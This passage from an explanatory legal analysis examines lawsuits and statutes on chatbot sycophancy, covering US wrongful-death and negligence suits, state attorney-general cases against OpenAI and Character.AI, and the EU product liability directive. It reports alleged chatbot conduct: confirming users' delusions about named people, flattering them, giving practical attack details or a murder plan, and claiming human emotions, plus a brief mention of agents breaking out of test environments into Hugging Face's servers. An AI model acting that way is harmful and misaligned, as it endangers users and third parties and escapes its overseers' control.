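Negligence requires a duty of care. Californian courts usually impose no liability for failing to protect someone from another person unless there is a special relationship, but they treat making the danger worse differently. In *Weirum v. RKO General*, a radio station was liable for making the danger worse when listeners driving for its contest caused the death of a motorist who wasn't taking part. If ChatGPT strengthened Soelberg's belief that his mother was dangerous, her estate can argue that OpenAI likewise increased the danger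 to her.

*Modisette v. Apple* (2018) is a helpful precedent for OpenAI. A driver who was allegedly using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, crashed into a family's car and killed their young daughter. The parents argued that Apple had patented a way to lock the app for drivers but had not used it. A California appeals court held that Apple owed them no duty and that its design was not the legal cause of the crash. However, FaceTime only distracted the driver, while ChatGPT allegedly gave Soelberg a reason to fear the person he killed.

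A killing is also a deliberate crime, and courts often hold that such a crime breaks the chain of causation. The Restatement (Second) of Torts makes an exception if the risk of that crime is part of what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar. Adams's estate must therefore show that confirming a user's delusions is careless partly because the user might become violent towards the people in them.

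Even if the estate wins, jurors can assign part of the responsibility to Soelberg. In California, that would reduce what OpenAI pays for non-financial losses, such as the loss of companionship, but not for financial losses. Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful-death claims in such cases to depend mainly on whether causation can be proved (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*).

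### Is harm to a named person foreseeable?

A man who thinks unknown agents are following him may move house or call the police. If he thinks his mother is trying to poison him, he has a reason to act against her and may see an attack as self-defence. A chatbot that confirms this belief strengthens that reason, and the conversation shows who is at risk. On this argument, harm to her is foreseeable even if he never mentions violence.

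There is less evidence that OpenAI actually foresaw users' attacks on other people. Its May 2025 post on the risks of sycophancy did not mention them, and the emails its leaders received that March described beliefs that do not obviously threaten anyone. Moore and colleagues published their finding that chatbots sometimes encouraged users' violent thoughts only after Adams had died.

OpenAI could also reply that most people with paranoid delusions never attack anyone, and that many users complain about their relatives. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the 560,000 weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 56 people, would attack someone they had named. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag about 5,650 people, of whom only about 50 were dangerous. Reporting everyone flagged to the police would expose thousands of ill people to investigation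 who would not have attacked anyone they had named.

This is a strong objection to requiring OpenAI to identify dangerous users, but a much weaker one to requiring a model that does not confirm such beliefs, because the company could apply that design to everyone without predicting who will become violent. The design does carry a risk, because some frightening beliefs are true. A woman who says her husband is tracking her phone may be right, and a chatbot that treated her as deluded could put her in danger. A safer reply would take her fear seriously without declaring it true, and suggest how she could check the phone and who she could ask for help.

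### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, including Tiru Chabba. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, a student named Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors allege ChatGPT gave Ikner advice on practical details of the attack, and that OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

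In her complaint, *Vandana Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Joshi mainly alleges that Ikner discussed loneliness, suicide, extremist politics, guns and school shootings with ChatGPT over several months, and that it failed to "connect the dots" or refer the conversations to a human reviewer. She also alleges that ChatGPT flattered Ikner by praising him, encouraging his delusions and endorsing his view that he was sane, but she does not describe it confirming a false belief about a particular person.

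The difference affects which design would have been safer. Soelberg's estate blames ChatGPT's memory for deepening his psychosis by building on earlier conversations. Joshi wants a memory that records a user's behaviour and mood so that the system can recognise a pattern of risk. OpenAI could in principle use past conversations to detect danger without letting the model draw on them to reinforce a delusion.

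Like the Raines, Joshi cites the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, although the company released it a week after the shooting. A less sycophantic model might have given Ikner much the same factual answers anyway. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT seems to have provided neutral information in answer to questions that did not obviously reveal a plan to kill. That is a fair point about many of the individual questions, but Joshi's case depends on what they revealed together. Jurors could judge that from an unusually full record. The Florida Phoenix reviewed 13,000 messages, according to Orlando Weekly.

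Another bystander, who was injured in the shooting but survived, relies more directly on sycophancy. In *Elizabeth Mall v. OpenAI Foundation*, she alleges "sycophantic assistance" by ChatGPT, a phrase that combines the two kinds of claim.

Joshi argues that OpenAI took on a duty to the public by promising to develop AI that benefits "all of humanity". This is a weak basis for a duty, because a general statement of purpose is not an undertaking to protect anyone in particular. The Florida rule on foreseeable risks that Judge Conway applied in *Garcia* gives her a better one.

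In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi responded in October to a different part of the company's defence, arguing that the First Amendment does not protect its conduct. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

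### When must a company warn someone?

The main precedent for a duty to warn is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university therapist that he intended to kill a woman the therapist could easily have identified, and he later killed her. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. According to Lawfare, 29 states now impose a duty to warn or protect, and another 17 allow therapists to disclose threats but do not require them to.

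Lawfare discusses whether AI companies should have a similar duty once they determine that a user is seriously dangerous. Like the therapist, a company may know about a danger that the victim does not. But it has not examined the user, and people might stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought it could report them. *Tarasoff* would be of little use to Adams's estate unless the unreleased conversations contain a threat or show that someone at OpenAI had read them.

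What OpenAI knew about the user is clearer in the suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, and its staff had discussed calling the police but decided against it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The company has asked a federal court to dismiss the suits. It denies having a psychotherapist's duty to warn, and says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

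OpenAI also says she complained about the newer, more cautious model, said she would switch to other AI tools, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. If so, making a chatbot safer may sometimes only send a dangerous user to a competitor, and a defendant could use this to dispute causation. The argument is weaker if the chatbot had already been strengthening the user's delusion for months.

In a stalking case from April 2026, a woman alleges that GPT-4o fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and produced false clinical reports, which he sent to her family and colleagues. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), she also alleges that OpenAI's software suspended his account in August 2025, that an employee restored it the next day although the chats named people he was targeting, and that the company took no action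 when she reported the abuse. OpenAI says it suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation, on 8 April. Five days later, a judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a further hearing in May. The order was a temporary precaution, not a finding that OpenAI was liable, but it shows that a living plaintiff can ask a court to intervene before the harm gets worse.

A North Carolina suit from November 2026 alleges that ChatGPT both fed a woman's false belief that her husband was abusive and wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. If the plaintiff can prove this, OpenAI could hardly argue that nothing in the conversation pointed to violence against the husband.

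## State lawsuits and new liability statutes

A state can sue a chatbot company without proving that the chatbot injured a particular person. Its attorney general usually relies on a consumer-protection statute, under which the main question is whether the company misled the public. By the end of October 2026, ten states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on these grounds, and Kentucky had sued Character Technologies. In most of the suits, the state cites sycophancy as evidence of deception or manipulation. Legislators in the United States and Europe have also begun to change liability rules, but few of the new laws mention sycophancy.

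### The eight suits of 14 October

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, explained that this lets each of them rely on state law and act for every resident who was hurt (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share the same lawyers and that long passages of the eight complaints are identical. The complaints are therefore not independent investigations. Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Blankinship, had recommended hiring a private firm for a contingent fee, normally a share of whatever the state recovers.

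The states' main charge is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it knew otherwise. Arkansas's 73-page complaint alleges that the chatbot has encouraged suicide, fed delusions, given bad medical advice and helped people plan violence, while OpenAI sold it as suitable for teenagers (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states also cite the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings, OpenAI's origins as a non-profit, and its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. The age ratings are the best of these examples because a parent may rely on one when deciding whether to allow an app, but can learn very little from OpenAI's corporate structure about how ChatGPT will answer a child.

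Sycophancy is relevant to two of the states' arguments. The states object to OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", and a model that abandons correct answers under pressure is neither. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, they also argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and taught it to imitate compassion so that users would trust it. They treat the agreement and false emotion as evidence that the company was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependence.

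The first argument is easier to prove. A state could test the model, show that it often agrees with users when they are wrong, and compare the results with the company's advertising. The second requires evidence of purpose, such as documents showing that OpenAI chose agreeable behaviour because it kept people using ChatGPT.

Arkansas sues under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a law on children's online privacy. Nebraska sues under two consumer statutes and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act (KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026)). The states also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as public health.

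Arkansas is seeking refunds, damages and $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. The total depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. The basic penalty could reach $200 million if the court counted each of 20,000 users who saw a false safety claim, but no more than $500,000 if it counted 50 false statements instead.

Arkansas also asks the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. It wants self-improving models banned until OpenAI shows they will act in line with human values. These requests respond mainly to incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke out of test environments and, in July, gained access to the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. They would do little to stop a chatbot from flattering its users. A separate California suit, filed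 in November, also concerns the Hugging Face incident, according to AP's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). Improved protections are relevant to whether a court should order changes, but they do not rebut the allegation that earlier safety claims were false.

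### Florida, Texas and Kentucky

Florida had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, and its suit is broader. Quartz (2026) lists ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state is therefore trying to prove both that ChatGPT is defective and that OpenAI lied about it.

Florida also gives the most explicit account of why a company might want its chatbot to agree with people. According to the Miami Herald, the state alleges that agreement prolongs conversations, and that longer conversations generate more data and make users more likely to subscribe. OpenAI can reply that its flat subscription fee gives it little reason to prolong conversations. Florida's point about data is a partial answer, because even a conversation that loses money may be useful for training. But Florida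 would still have to show that OpenAI wanted longer conversations for their training data.

Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind" and a footnote reading "Not so", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The statement is a weaker example of deception than it looks, because courts often treat vague praise of one's own product as sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on, and a company can have safety in mind and still fail to make its product safe. OpenAI pointed to its age-prediction tool, which gives users of uncertain age the more protective version of ChatGPT. In September, Florida asked the court to halt ChatGPT's development while the case continues.

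Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October under its deceptive-practices statute and a law on children's online safety. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the allegation that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions and characteristics" to win trust and increase engagement. This alleged deception is in the chatbot's own replies, whereas the safety claim is about OpenAI's marketing. A court would have to consider whether a reasonable user believes a chatbot that says it cares, which most adults probably do not, though a lonely 13-year-old might.

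Texas wants a ban on ChatGPT for minors, independent safety reviews and $10,000 per violation, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). Its petition repeats Florida's phrase "a web of deceit", so it also isn't fully independent support for the other states' allegations. Klibanoff reports in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) that Elon Musk, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, is funding the Senate campaign of Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general. This funding is a reason to read the state's press releases with care, but it doesn't affect whether the claims are true.

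Kentucky filed the first state suit over harm from a chatbot on 8 January 2026. It sued Character Technologies the day after the company told a court that it was settling with Megan Garcia and other families (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026)). A private settlement does not stop a state from suing over the same product. Kentucky alleges unfair and deceptive practices in "psychologically manipulative interactions with minors" (Frances, Pierre and Simpson's *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026)). Character.AI sells conversation with characters, which makes it harder for the company to call human-like behaviour a side effect. The company had already barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025, after the families sued.

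No ruling on the merits had been reported in any of these suits by early December 2026. Other states are still gathering evidence. A coalition of 42 attorneys general sent chatbot companies a letter warning about sycophantic and delusional outputs in December 2025, and subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026. The subpoena covers how the company keeps users engaged and handles sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it would engage constructively. If it hands over the results of its A/B tests, the states could learn what families have had to infer from transcripts. The 2025 letter also makes it difficult for any company that received it to deny knowing about the risk since then.

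### Deception, unfairness and defect compared

Many state consumer statutes borrow two tests from the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The details differ by state, but in outline the claims compare with a design-defect claim as follows:

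| | Deception | Unfairness | Design defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | For penalties, a state usually need not prove that anyone was hurt | A likely injury to consumers can be enough | A particular person must have suffered harm |
| Causation | The statement must be likely to mislead; refunds and damages may require more | The practice must cause the injury or be likely to | The defect must have caused that person's harm |
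| Intent | Often unnecessary, though some statutes and penalties require knowledge | Usually unnecessary | Unnecessary under strict liability |
| Remedy | Penalties, refunds and orders to change the practice | The same | Compensation, and sometimes punitive damages |

State suits differ most from private suits on causation. Frances and colleagues expect companies to argue that a person's heavy use of a chatbot was a symptom of an illness that had arisen independently. That argument could defeat a family's whole claim. It is largely irrelevant when a state seeks penalties for false advertising, because the state need only show that the advertising was likely to mislead. A state that also wants damages, or money to repair a public nuisance, must also address causation.

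The sums can also be much larger. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had concealed risks to children and ordered it to pay $375 million for violating New Mexico's consumer-protection law. In the same week the Los Angeles jury awarded Kaley $6 million. The New Mexico verdict shows that jurors will impose heavy penalties on a company for failing to tell the public about risks, though the case did not concern a chatbot.

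An unfairness claim fits sycophancy better than a deception claim does, because the state does not have to find a false advertisement. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments tended to mistake sycophancy for objectivity, which helps the state's case because people can hardly avoid an influence they do not notice. Substantial injury is harder to show. Being less willing to apologise after a quarrel probably would not qualify, so a state would need to rely on more serious harms, for which the evidence is weaker. OpenAI could also point to users who benefit from a warm chatbot.

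A company has a weaker First Amendment defence against a deception claim, because the amendment does not protect misleading advertising. A court could forbid OpenAI to call ChatGPT reliable, and the order would not restrict what ChatGPT may write. But an order to make the chatbot less agreeable, or to stop it from expressing affection, would revive the dispute over speech that *Garcia* left open.

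Public nuisance is the least certain of the states' theories. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid marketing, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. By contrast, Judge Gonzalez Rogers largely allowed school districts to pursue nuisance claims against social media companies. Because each of the eight suits is in a different state court, OpenAI could win on nuisance in some states and lose in others.

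### Statutes that change who can sue and for what

The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products, which would settle the question that divided judges in the social media cases. It would create a federal product-liability claim for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue. The bill would also stop developers from using their terms of service to waive users' rights and leave states free to adopt stronger protection.

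The bill, which Congress has not enacted, would mainly remove the argument that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. It would do little to settle what makes an agreeable chatbot defective. A family would still have to show what a reasonable design would have been and that the chatbot's design caused the harm.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore could not defend itself by saying that nobody chose the words ChatGPT wrote, but it can still dispute causation or foreseeability.

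California's SB 243, which took effect on the same day, deals with companion chatbots. The statute defines these as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, so a general assistant such as ChatGPT may qualify as well as Character.AI. The operator's main duties are:

- It must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise.
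- It must have, and publish, a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm.
- It must remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
- It must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors.

Anyone injured by an operator's violation of these rules can sue for a court order, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed sum makes it worthwhile to sue over a small loss, but the person must still connect the injury to the violation. Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a companion app for five hours without a reminder, and the app keeps agreeing that his parents hate him. Only the missing reminder breaks the law, so he would have to show that it contributed to his injury. That may be difficult, because Cheng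 and colleagues found that sycophantic replies influenced people just as much when they knew an AI had written them.

An earlier draft of SB 243 would also have required operators to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Legislators removed that requirement, the part of the bill aimed most directly at engagement optimisation.

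A second California bill, AB 1064, came closer to outlawing sycophancy. It would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably prioritise validating a child's beliefs over accuracy or safety, or engagement over its safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, fearing that it might amount to a complete ban for minors. The wording made his concern reasonable, because no developer could guarantee that a model would never validate a child's mistaken belief. A workable law would need a measurable threshold, such as a maximum failure rate on an agreed test.

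Washington's HB 2225, enacted in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, instead prohibits particular manipulative techniques for prolonging a minor's emotional relationship with a companion chatbot, such as excessive praise meant to build attachment. This is easier to apply to a transcript than a general ban on validation, but it is again hard to prove that anyone at the company meant the praise to have that effect.

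### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration and some members of Congress want a single national AI policy instead of differing state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law to override them, but barred officials from proposing to override state protections for children.

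An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the states' suits can continue unless Congress or a court intervenes. Even a federal law that overrode state AI rules might not affect these suits, because statutes against deceptive practices apply to every business. SB 243 is more vulnerable because it regulates AI specifically, though its rules for minors are in an area the order told officials to leave alone.

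The attorneys general present their suits as a response to federal inaction. Kris Kobach of Kansas told reporters that members of Congress had submitted more than 150 AI bills, most of which had not had a committee vote. He called it "foolish" to wait and said many in Congress seemed unwilling to restrain AI companies. OpenAI says it would prefer industry-wide policies. This is a reasonable position, because an order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to offer a more flattering chatbot.

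### The European directive

The European Union has gone further than any American legislature in adapting product liability to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a software update that substantially changes a product can bring it under the new rules.

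To see how the directive works, suppose a developer releases a chatbot model in January 2027. In March, a woman in Munich with bipolar disorder tells it that she feels wonderful and wants to stop taking lithium. Over three weeks it praises her self-knowledge and agrees that her doctors are holding her back. She stops taking the lithium, becomes manic and spends a month in hospital.

She would not have to argue that the chatbot is a product, because the directive covers software. Its recitals, which guide courts on what the text means, confirm that this includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet. However, the recitals also say that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice drew a similar line in 2021, when it held that a column telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours did not make the newspaper a defective product. The developer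 would compare its chatbot's replies to that column. The woman would answer that her complaint is about how the software behaves with anyone who seeks approval, not one piece of bad advice. Her argument is close to Judge Conway's distinction between an app and the ideas it expresses. European courts have yet to decide which side of that distinction a chatbot's replies fall on.

Her injury qualifies because the directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health as well as physical injury. Distress without a diagnosis or a broken friendship would not qualify. This rule is clearer than those in many American courts, although plaintiffs there can sometimes recover money for distress that the directive excludes.

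The software is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court must consider its foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A newer, safer model does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. The woman would therefore have a stronger case if she showed that this model endorsed stopping medication far more often than other models available in January 2027.

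The developer holds most of the evidence for that. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Her transcript and a psychiatrist's report might be enough to obtain the model's sycophancy tests. American discovery is usually broader, so this right matters most in European countries where claimants have had little access to their opponents' files.

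The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But the directive requires courts to presume a defect in some circumstances, including when the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered or the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to rebut the presumption.

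These rules would help her most in answering the argument that nobody can trace a reply through a model's internal settings. They would help less with her medical history, because people with bipolar disorder often stop taking lithium without encouragement, and the developer could argue that this has nothing to do with the complexity of its software. If she had written in her first message that she had already thrown the tablets away, the developer might well rebut any presumption of causation.

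The developer could also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it released the model, though member states may restrict this defence. The defence would probably fail in 2027, because researchers had published evidence of sycophancy in five commercial assistants more than three years earlier.

The woman would sue under German law, because the directive binds governments, which must each write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do so in December 2025. In a country that missed the deadline, a claimant could not enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges there would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they could, and the claimant might be able to seek compensation from the state for the delay.
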